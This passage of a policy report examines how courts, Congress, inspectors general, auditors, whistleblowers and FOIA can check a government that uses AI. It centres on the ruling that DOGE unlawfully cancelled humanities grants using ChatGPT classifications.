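McMahon ruled that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. Congress gave control of them to the endowment's chair, and a president cannot transfer it by executive order. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE only gave advice, but McMahon found that DOGE had made the decisions at the endowment.

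She also ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had penalised private speech for its viewpoint and its association with the Biden administration. She found that they violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection too, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. Fox testified that a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which white men killed dozens of Black Americans, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

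The government argued that voters had elected a president with different priorities, and that the First Amendment does not require it to fund every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set its own priorities for future grants, within the law. But Congress had told the endowment to support work on minority and tribal cultures, and DOGE had treated those subjects as reasons to take back money already awarded.

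The government's lawyers also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this, holding that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists, and the government could not name one answer that Fox had reviewed and rejected.

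Other judges do not have to follow a district court's ruling, but the government will find it harder to use this defence again. The case was unusually easy to prove, though. A more careful official could have asked ChatGPT a neutral-sounding question, such as which projects would reach the fewest people, and stopped when the list included enough of the grants he disliked.

The part of the ruling that depends on who canceled the grants may be vulnerable on appeal. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and a judge who rules without a trial is not supposed to weigh conflicting testimony. McMahon disregarded his testimony because she found that the documents overwhelmingly contradicted it. The discrimination rulings do not depend on who decided, since even an official with the power to cancel grants may not use it to punish a viewpoint. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court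 in New York, is considering the equal-protection question, according to the case page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group.

### Grants restored, but not paid

McMahon declared the cancellations void. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and inform every recipient. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds or using the cancellations as a reason to give the money to someone else. But she did not order it to pay the grantees.

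Under the Tucker Act, people who say the government owes them more than $10,000 under a contract generally have to sue in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to stop an agency from acting unlawfully. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled grants may belong there too, at least in part. A grantee may therefore have to win in two courts, one to get her grant back and the other to get her money.

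McMahon had already suspended the cancellations in July 2025 and kept the money from going elsewhere. The endowment still refused to release any more of it while the case continued, according to the Authors Guild's *Industry & Advocacy News*. Other grantees face the same problem. In August 2026, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze on climate and infrastructure grants but said it could not force agencies to pay them (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

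### Who can sue

To sue in federal court, people need standing, which means they must show that the defendant has harmed them in a specific way that a court could remedy. The humanities grantees had lost money and had letters that proved it. The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, explains that membership groups can also sue if they document harm to at least one member. But McMahon dismissed the groups' claims about the endowment's closed programmes and lost staff, partly for lack of standing. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which brought the case with two other groups, appealed in August 2025. The appeals court was due to hear the argument on 29 May 2026, according to ACLS (2026).

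An automated system can harm people who never find out about it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue, because they could not show that anyone was watching them. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could seek damages for the false flags. By the same logic, someone whom a government model wrongly scores as a fraud risk may be unable to sue until an official acts on the score, and the official's letter may not mention the model.

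Automation can also make it easier to sue as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women bring one discrimination case against Walmart, because thousands of local managers had used their own judgment about pay and promotion. At the endowment, the same people had applied one process to everyone, so McMahon let the grantees sue as a class. It is harder for an agency to argue that each case was different if it has replaced a thousand caseworkers with one model.

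### Was there a decision to review?

A decision is final under the Administrative Procedure Act when the agency has finished deciding and the result has legal consequences, as when a letter cancels a grant. A score that moves someone to the top of an audit list probably isn't final, because officials have yet to act on it, even if they always audit the people at the top.

The act also applies only to agencies, and DOGE was part of the president's own office. In a different lawsuit, the government had called DOGE an agency to justify sending its staff into other departments, but declined to say it was one under the laws on disclosure, privacy and judicial review. McMahon avoided deciding whether DOGE was an agency by using an older power of the courts to stop officials who act without any legal authority. The Supreme Court narrowly limits that power, which would not help someone who only thinks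 an agency misread a statute or did its work badly.

Because of this and the dispute over the Tucker Act, McMahon did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so she never decided whether asking ChatGPT an undefined question is an unreasonable way to choose grants. If DOGE had used an equally careless but nondiscriminatory process, and McDonald had approved the results, the grantees would have had a much weaker case.

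### Getting the reasons

Judges generally uphold an agency's action only for the reasons it gave at the time, and they look for those reasons in the record the agency hands over. Under the presumption of regularity, they usually assume that this record is complete. In the case before McMahon, the government first produced 27 documents, which did not reveal Fox's keyword search or his use of ChatGPT. After she ruled in December 2025 that this was not enough, it produced about 3,700 more. She found that the government had wrongly told her the first set was complete.

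Once the grantees had the files, the use of AI made their case easier to prove. An official who skims a thousand grant descriptions rarely writes down why she disliked each one, but Fox's spreadsheet kept all the AI's answers. In a future case, AI could instead help an agency hide its reasons. The April 2025 notices were nearly identical, which helped show that nobody had considered the grants individually. A language model could have written 1,400 different letters, each citing details of the project and the terms of the grant, and a judge who presumed regularity might have accepted them without asking for the prompts.

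Some evidence may never reach a judge. McDonald had set his messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to delete within days, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The scholarly groups asked McMahon to presume that the lost messages would have hurt the government's case. She refused because the groups had won without the messages and had not shown that officials meant to keep evidence from them.

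In national security cases, the government can also claim that evidence is a state secret. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the disputed accident report on a military plane crash. When the report became public decades later, many readers found no military secrets in it. The government could use the same privilege to withhold the instructions for a military or intelligence agency's AI system. These agencies also publish the least about their AI.

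### Systems that agencies could not explain

Courts were reviewing simpler automated systems long before ChatGPT, and challengers often won because the government could not show how a system had reached its results. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court made the state disclose it, experts found that it relied on badly flawed data. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

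In 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care disabled people should get and used an algorithm instead. One woman with cerebral palsy lost 24 of her 56 hours a week. The litigation revealed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly. But a state judge struck the system down in 2018 because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change. A state that announced the same faulty system properly could have met that requirement.

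Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's formula and could dismiss those who scored badly. The company kept the formula secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let their due process claim go to trial, and the district settled. He did not order the company to disclose the formula. In his view, a district could respect a trade secret but might then have to stop using secret scores to dismiss people.

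The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model secret so that people could not learn to evade it. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. Dutch law allows public-interest groups to bring such cases, so the groups that sued did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged.

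The American law professor Danielle Citron anticipated this problem in "Technological Due Process" (2008). When officials make a rule, the public can comment on it, and anyone it is applied to can usually ask for a hearing. But a programmer who turns the rule into code can change its meaning without either safeguard. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted automated systems to record which rules they applied in each case, and she wanted agencies to test those systems and publish the code. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer.

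Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in "Regulating by Robot" (2017) that existing law could accommodate machine learning. Courts decide how much procedure due process requires by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of error and the burden that more procedure would place on the government. An algorithm could do well on that test if it makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Courts already accept complicated computer models when an agency explains a model's purpose and shows that it works. On this view, an agency can justify a machine-learning system without being able to explain every result.

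The humanities case partly supports both sides. McMahon needed no new law about AI to strike down the cancellations. Fox also could not have passed Coglianese and Lehr's test, because he had not defined DEI or measured how often ChatGPT was wrong. But nothing required him to do either before the notices went out, and the grantees learned of ChatGPT's role only after months of arguing over documents. Citron's safeguards would have applied earlier, when they could have prevented the harm.

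### Faster than a court

DOGE cancelled the grants three weeks after first meeting the endowment's leaders, and the final ruling came 13 months later. A government shutdown halted the case in October 2025, and the two sides fought over documents into February. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Pennsylvania State University, was due to receive $60,000 for a book about a 1962 temple theft. She said the endowment had required her to take a year's leave for it. Her grant would have ended on 30 April 2026, a week before McMahon ruled.

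Judges can act much faster in an emergency. In February 2025, a judge blocked DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems within a day of being asked. But Judge McMahon's first injunction came 114 days after most of the notices went out. If an automated system ended benefits for a thousand people a day, 114,000 people would lose them in that time.

Governments can also end a case by withdrawing whatever the plaintiffs are challenging. In January 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo freezing a wide range of federal grants and loans, then rescinded the memo two days later. An appeals court has since lifted a judge's order against the freeze because the withdrawal left nothing to decide, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. An agency could rewrite an AI system's instructions in an afternoon, and again whenever somebody sued. Courts often let a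 case continue if they think the agency will resume its old conduct, but the plaintiffs would first have to learn what the new instructions said.

A court order also may not protect everyone affected. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that district judges probably lack the power to issue "universal" injunctions, which also protect people who have not sued. One good argument for this limit is that, without it, opponents of a policy can file in several courts and need only one judge to agree, while the government has to win every time. Administrations of both parties have complained that a single judge could halt a national policy.

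But the limit makes speed more useful to an executive that acts on thousands of people at once, because it can keep acting against everyone who has not found a lawyer. Before McMahon's first order, other judges had restored humanities grants only to particular plaintiffs, including University of California researchers and one professor in Arizona, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). *CASA* left class actions available, and McMahon used one to protect the other grantees. Class actions will work best where a system treats everyone alike. If the system uses different data and gives different reasons for each person, the government can argue that a court must examine each case separately.

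The surest way to stop a government from acting faster than courts can review is to make it wait before its decisions take effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it cuts off their payments. The rule costs money, because the state keeps paying some people who turn out not to qualify. But an agency that has to offer a hearing first gains much less from being able to make a thousand decisions a day. Grants and contracts usually have weaker protection, and the government claimed in the humanities grant notices that "exceptional circumstances" made even the normal notification process impossible.

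## Can legislatures, inspectors general and auditors keep up with an executive that uses AI?

Unlike courts, which can act only when somebody with standing sues, a legislature can open an inquiry whenever it chooses, and it controls the government's money. But its members first have to learn that something is wrong, and they have often learned this from people who work in the executive.

### Patrols and alarms

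In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In a "police patrol", members and their staff routinely inspect a sample of what agencies do, looking for problems. With "fire alarms", they set up procedures that let other people notice problems and complain, and they investigate when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling because members sensibly prefer alarms, not because they neglect oversight, as critics had claimed. Patrols, they said, waste time on agencies that are doing nothing wrong, whereas a complaint concerns something voters care about, and members can take credit for dealing with it.

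A veteran whose disability payment stops will call her representative whether a clerk or a program stopped it, but she knows only about her own case. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10,000 applications spread across the country's 435 congressional districts, and one person in ten complains to Congress. Each member's office would get two or three complaints, and the rejections would look like ordinary mistakes. An employee who had seen the system's instructions could have told Congress that the errors had a single cause.

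Automation mainly reduces complaints from employees. The scholars at Lawfare list scandals that came out because soldiers or officials spoke up, including the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Operation Fast and Furious, a botched federal gun-tracking operation. They expect the government to build AI systems that keep its secrets, which could lead officials to use AI for their most controversial work.

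If 20 employees know about an abuse, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it is about 64 percent. If only three know, the chance falls to about 14 percent. An AI system can keep a full record of its instructions, which is better evidence than an employee's memory. But Congress can use that record only if somebody preserves it and hands it over.

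Agencies can obstruct patrols too. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, says officials refused to let him into USAID and repeatedly delayed his visits to immigration facilities. In July 2026 he introduced a bill to guarantee members access to federal buildings, according to Government Executive's *Oversight* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security had required a week's notice for visits to immigration detention centres, arguing that surprise visits take officers away from their work, but a judge blocked that rule in March. A member who gets into a detention centre can count the people in a cell, but she would need staff who know how to test software to find out how a model chose whom to send there.

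### Congress's technical staff

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office eventually had about 140 staff and wrote some 750 reports. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding it to save roughly $20 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long and other bodies could do the same work. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third that year.

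GAO, Congress's audit office, has since taken over part of this work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which grew to more than 100 people. GAO had roughly 3,500 employees in 2025, compared with about two million civilian employees in the executive branch. If each AI use took one specialist two weeks to examine, a team of 100 would need well over a year to get through the 3,611 uses in the federal inventory. Most of those uses are too minor to need a full audit, but the important ones would need checking more than once because an agency can rewrite a model's instructions in minutes.

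The executive is also short of experts. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at several agencies said they had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals. The companies that sell the systems have much of the knowledge, so Congress may sometimes learn more from a supplier than from the agency using its product.

In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, to $415.4 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). Roll Call's *House subcommittee advances Legislative Branch spending bill* (2025) reported that Democrats called this retribution for GAO's findings that Trump had illegally withheld money. Congress ultimately kept the budget about level. But more money would not help if members ignored the auditors' findings. LegBranch's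 *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes Brookings scholar Elaine Kamarck's complaint that Congress disregards GAO's list of high-risk federal programmes. She proposed a new office to collect warnings from all the watchdogs and present them each year when Congress writes the budget.

### Inspectors general after January 2025

Inspectors general work inside agencies, so they can usually see records that Congress would have to request. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires them to report to both the head of the agency and Congress. A president may dismiss them but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal.

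On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general with a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law but refused to reinstate them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she reasoned that losing 30 days in the job was not the irreparable harm needed for an injunction. If she had reinstated them, Trump could also have given the required notice and dismissed them again a month later. She postponed deciding on other remedies, such as back pay, until after *Trump v. Slaughter*, and in July 2026 told both sides to prepare their next motions.

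The 30 days would have given Congress time to ask what each inspector general was investigating and to object. Reyes's reasoning makes sense for the eight people seeking reinstatement, but it leaves Congress without the warning it wrote into the law.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports in the half-year to March 2026, compared with the 2020–2024 average. By the end of May, the average office's staff was 19 percent smaller than in December 2024. The Partnership, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, first put the fall in audit reports at 6 percent, then raised it to 15 percent after changing how it counted audits at Veterans Affairs.

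A government shutdown took up 43 days, nearly a quarter, of that half-year and may explain part of the decline. The shutdown probably does not explain all of it, because the three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff, at the Treasury, the Education Department and HUD, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports. HUD's office issued 59 percent fewer reports. HUD is also the department where DOGE promoted its tool for finding regulations to repeal.

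Most of the inspectors general the Senate has confirmed since January 2025 had worked in one of Trump's administrations. Don Berthiaume, the Justice Department's new inspector general, is an exception. He has spent much of his career in inspectors general's offices and was once a whistleblower. The Partnership also found that the administration had put political appointees into the inspector general offices at HUD and the Labor Department. An employee who wants to report a misused AI system may be unwilling to risk going to someone who has served the president, even though that service does not prove that the person will protect the president.

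Inspectors general also share a council, which trains their staff and runs a confidential hotline for whistleblowers. Nearly 30 of their offices relied on it for their websites, a former inspector general told CBS News. From October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money that Congress had approved for the council. A spokesperson said inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan", according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*. The decision also cut off funding for the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which had found the questionable Social Security numbers on pandemic loan applications. Two Republican senators, Collins and Grassley, asked the budget office to reverse the decision. In November the office released nearly $4.3 million, enough to run the council until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration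 resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

In July 2026 House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the inspectors general's council. A group of nonprofits opposed it in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have the White House budget director, who had withheld the council's money, mediate disputes that inspectors general brought to him.

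### The case for watchdogs the president can remove

Soskin (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, took the president's side, although Trump had dismissed him as inspector general of the Transportation Department. He argued that inspectors general use executive power when they investigate people, and so must answer to the president and, through him, to the voters. In his view, they owed their independence to a tradition of new presidents keeping them on, not to the law. He had warned colleagues that seeming to favour one administration's priorities would endanger this tradition. The tradition was never firm, since Ronald Reagan dismissed all the inspectors general in 1981 and later reappointed only some.

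Inspectors general need oversight too, and the council has a committee that investigates complaints against senior staff in their offices. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found that the committee handled many cases late and did not properly document everything it should have. The House Oversight Committee (2026) cited these failures in a letter to the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, whom Trump had nominated to replace one of the inspectors general who sued.

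But voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and a president who can dismiss an investigator without explanation can keep them from finding out. The 1978 law handled this fairly sensibly by letting the president remove any inspector general as long as he told Congress first. *Slaughter* was about whether Congress can restrict a president's grounds for dismissing officials, so Congress can still argue that it may require notice and reasons.

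*Slaughter* has a more direct effect on the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who lose their jobs. No more than two of its three members may come from the same party. In 2025 Trump dismissed Cathy Harris, a Democrat, without giving a reason, and for months the board had too few members to decide cases. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Both remaining members are Republicans. A president can now dismiss a member who rules in favor of an employee he wanted to fire.

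The Office of Special Counsel investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers. Because the office has a single head, that person's protection from removal was already weak after the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Trump removed Hampton Dellinger, a Biden appointee, before his five-year term ended, and Dellinger dropped his lawsuit over the removal in March 2025. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Charles Baldis, the office's chief counsel, to lead it.

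GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress. The comptroller general, who runs it, serves one fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that he may not exercise executive power because Congress can remove him. *Slaughter* therefore does not threaten GAO's audits, although a president might use its reasoning against any GAO power that looks executive. But the president nominates the comptroller general, and Trump gained the right to nominate a new one when Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

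### What auditors have managed to see

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. In May 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its AI uses to the public, as the law requires. For a GAO report on buying AI, auditors examined 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials, according to FedScoop. They found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some of a model's output with its partners because it had not obtained the data rights in the contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

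Inventories, contracts and interviews can show whether an agency manages AI competently. They would not have revealed the question about DEI that Justin Fox asked ChatGPT, which became public through a lawsuit, or the instructions for the contract tool at Veterans Affairs, which became public through ProPublica.

Logs have been of some help in GAO's audits of DOGE. At the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces workers' right to organise, GAO checked the sign-in records of DOGE staff's accounts from 16 April to 25 July 2025 and found no sign-ins. But the check did not cover early March, when, according to Daniel Berulis, who worked on the board's computer systems, DOGE staff removed data. The board denied this. Even a complete sign-in log would show only who opened a system and when. To check an AI-assisted decision, an auditor would also need the prompts and outputs, as a judge would,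 and the exact version of the model.

Auditors elsewhere have looked more closely. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using and found that six did not meet basic requirements on matters such as bias and security. The police, for instance, had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would happen.

American agencies don't always cooperate even with simpler requests. The health department gave GAO many of the documents it wanted about DOGE's access to data, but did not provide screenshots or a routine walk-through of the systems, according to a news report reposted in beSpacific's *Agencies won’t hand over records for investigation into how DOGE accessed data*. In August 2026 GAO reported that at least 206 people had worked for DOGE in posts at the White House or its offices. The White House did not respond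 to GAO's requests for their training records and financial disclosures.

NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reported that some agencies had not acknowledged that an audit was under way. GAO's leaders told staff to consider narrowing their requests to reluctant agencies, and to track missed deadlines so that members of Congress could apply pressure. GAO can also sue for records, but when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 over his energy task force, a judge ruled that the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress has since strengthened GAO's right to go to court.

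### What subpoenas can reach

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Until then, they can only request records or hope that GAO obtains them, because the minority party generally cannot issue subpoenas. Once in the majority, their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. Changing the law will be much harder, because Trump can veto their bills.

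House rules let the Oversight Committee investigate almost anything, but the Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just to make them public, and that an inquiry must serve a legislative purpose. A committee considering rules for government AI could easily meet that test when it asks an agency for prompts, test results or contracts.

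Congress could send the same subpoena to the company that supplied the agency's AI model. Congress does not accept trade secrets or confidential contracts as excuses for not answering. If the company refuses, a statute lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena. That statute does not cover executive officials acting in their official capacity, so suppliers may be easier to compel than agencies. But some suppliers agree not to keep their customers' prompts, and Congress could not get those prompts from them.

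Officials can refuse a congressional subpoena if the president claims executive privilege, which protects some confidential advice and deliberations. Presidents of both parties have argued that without it their staff would stop giving frank advice. The House can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and has declined when the official was following the president's instructions. The House can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after Trump had left office. A dispute that began in February 2027 and lasted as long would end after Trump's second term.

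Spending bills give Congress a quicker way to apply pressure, because a president who vetoes one may have to shut down part of the government. In August 2026 senators from both parties agreed on a funding bill that would temporarily freeze a proposed rule requiring political appointees to approve federal grants. Congress could also refuse to pay for an AI system unless the agency saved its prompts and let auditors see them. It could fund more auditors too. That money would be safer at GAO than with the inspectors general, because the White House budget office controls when executive agencies, but not GAO, receive their funds.

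## Can employees, reporters and citizens still find out what the government did?

Before Congress can send a useful subpoena, somebody usually has to tell it what to ask about.

On 16 March 1968 American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had tried to stop them, told his superiors the same day, but the officers who looked into it concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident. The truth came out because Ron Ridenhour, a helicopter gunner who had not been there, heard about the massacre from soldiers he knew and asked others until he was sure. In March 1969 he wrote to about 30 officials and members of Congress. The Army opened an investigation and charged a lieutenant, William Calley, in September. The reporter Seymour Hersh got a tip about the case and published the story in November.

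Ridenhour could write his letter about the My Lai massacre because soldiers who had taken part told him about it as a friend. If an AI agent searches tax files for damaging information about a president's critics, no employee carries out the search and can later talk about it. The people who write the agent's instructions or run the computers could still leak, and they might have far more to disclose. Daniel Ellsberg had to photocopy the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers in 1969, whereas Chelsea Manning downloaded hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files in 2010. AI may therefore make leaks rarer but, if the system keeps its logs, more complete.

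### Reading what employees write

Agencies watched suspected leakers long before they had AI. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration put monitoring software on the computers of five scientists who had complained about its approval of medical imaging devices. The agency suspected them of illegally leaking a manufacturer's trade secrets. But the software also captured their messages to congressional staff, lawyers and reporters, and the files ran to about 80,000 pages. The New York Times found out because a contractor had posted the files online by mistake. An agency that needs people to read all this material can watch only a few employees, but the AI monitoring that Rozenshtein describes could cover everyone.

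In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* reported that DOGE might already be using AI to monitor staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Two sources said Trump appointees had told managers that DOGE was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications, including on Microsoft Teams. Reuters could not confirm this. The EPA replied that it was not using AI "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", but did not directly address whether it was using AI to monitor its staff. EPIC (2025) began investigating this report and a similar one about the Department of Veterans Affairs.

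The rumour could have silenced people whether or not it was true. One EPA manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." But nearly 20 people with knowledge of DOGE's operations still talked to Reuters.

Governments have good reasons to monitor some of what their employees do. After Manning's leak, President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, turned out to have been posting secret documents in an online chat group. Colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job, but some failed to report it fully. Software that flagged his unusual searches might have exposed him earlier.

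Software that looks for stolen secrets tracks which files employees open or copy, and doesn't need information about their views of the president. But an agency that also stores its employees' messages can switch from looking for stolen secrets to looking for disloyalty by changing a language model's instructions, and the employees would not see the change.

Researchers have tested whether surveillance makes people keep quiet, though mostly on members of the public. In a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, some participants read a reminder that the government monitors online activity. Those who thought such monitoring was justified became less willing to voice an opinion they believed was unpopular. In experiments published in 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that people monitored by an AI system felt less free and complained more than people monitored by a human. These participants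 had no jobs to lose, so employees may be less willing to complain.

In a 2010 survey of federal employees, the Merit Systems Protection Board asked those who had reported wrongdoing what happened next. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source said they had suffered reprisals or threats. Monitoring employees makes it easier to identify the source, so it would probably deter some reports even if nobody used it for that purpose.

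### Finding the source through the reporter

The government can also look for leakers by searching reporters' records and devices. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden-era policy that had mostly stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records to find their sources. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, who covered the cuts to the federal workforce for The Washington Post, and took her phone and computers. They were investigating a contractor accused of keeping classified documents, and she was not a suspect. But more than a thousand federal employees, most of them unconnected to the contractor, had contacted her during the previous year. The next month a magistrate judge decided that the court, rather than the government, would search the devices.

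Prosecutors sometimes need to find whoever leaked a secret that could get people killed. But if they seize a reporter's phone to do it, they also get the messages of everyone else who wrote to that reporter. An investigator could then use a language model to sort a thousand conversations by agency and complaint in an afternoon.

Reporters have also lost some of their ordinary access. In October 2025 most large news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept new rules under which reporters could lose their passes for asking officials for unauthorised information. The Pentagon said the rules protected national security. The New York Times challenged them in court.

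### Who can speak without losing the job

In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money on hotels, shortly after it had warned of a possible hijacking. He told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency dropped the plan within a day. Three years later, after finding out that he was the source, the agency dismissed him for disclosing sensitive information. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015. It held that the whistleblower law can protect a disclosure even to a reporter, unless a statute specifically forbids it or the information is classified, and that an agency's own regulation is not enough to remove this protection.

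Officials whose posts the president moves into Schedule Policy/Career could not rely on that ruling because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the ban on retaliation does not cover them. They also could not turn to the Office of Special Counsel.

These employees keep some protection. The administration requires each agency to forbid retaliation in its own rules, but this leaves enforcement to the agency that the employee has accused. A 1912 law also forbids anyone to interfere with a federal employee's right to give information to Congress, though it gives fired employees no procedure for getting their jobs back. The schedule should eventually cover only about one federal employee in fifty, but that group includes many of the people most likely to see an unlawful instruction while it is still a draft.

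### When a prompt is a public record

Since 1966 the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has let anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency is supposed to reply within 20 working days, and can withhold only records covered by one of nine exemptions, such as those for classified information, trade secrets and internal advice. If an official asks a chatbot to criticise a draft policy, the prompt could count as a record, but the agency might still be allowed to withhold it as internal advice.

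In practice, people wait much longer than 20 days. Americans made more than 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025, according to the National Archives. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that the backlog grew from about 72,000 requests in 2012 to 222,000 in 2024, and that the Food and Drug Administration once told a court it would need until 2074 to process a single request. Baron and Wilczek expect AI to help agencies search and redact documents faster. Some agencies have tried to reduce their backlogs in other ways. American Oversight's *Access to Information* lists a court victory in August 2026 over the Energy Department's policy of purging requests.

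FOIA gives people a right to records, not to explanations, so a requester gets nothing if the agency did not keep the prompt. A separate statute, the Federal Records Act, determines what agencies must keep. In August 2026 the archives issued the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which leaves each agency to judge its own AI material. The main test is how officials used it:

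| Material | Is it a federal record? |
|---|---|
| Prompt saved in an agency system and used for official purposes | Probably |
| AI answer saved there and used for official business | Probably |
| Answer that nobody acted on | Probably not |
| Log kept only for an employee's own convenience | Probably not |
| Code or model that an agency wrote or significantly changed | Yes |
| Ordinary commercial model, such as ChatGPT | No |

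Justin Fox's spreadsheet of ChatGPT answers about humanities grants would easily qualify as a federal record, because DOGE used it to decide which grants to cancel. A more careful official might leave no record of using AI. She could ask a chatbot on a public website which programmes the president's opponents rely on, read the answer and write her own memo. The National Archives advises that an agency has not necessarily "received" something that is only on a company's platform, so the chatbot's answer might not count as a federal record.

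Even a prompt that counts as a record may not be kept. If an official uses it to produce another record, such as a report, the agency may treat the prompt as an "intermediary" record and destroy it once the report exists. An agency must keep evidence that it needs for a lawsuit, but often nobody has sued by then. The agency also doesn't have to preserve the commercial model. Companies often replace their models, so a few years later a judge may be unable to run the same prompt on the same model.

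The archives' approach is fairly reasonable, since agencies have never had to keep every rough note and already create billions of records a year. But the rule works least well when an official has something to hide, because she decides whether to save the question.

The U.S. Army (2025) has taken a stricter approach, telling those in charge of its AI systems to manage prompts and AI-generated content as records. It also warned that people could use the same tools to evade the Freedom of Information Act "on a large scale".

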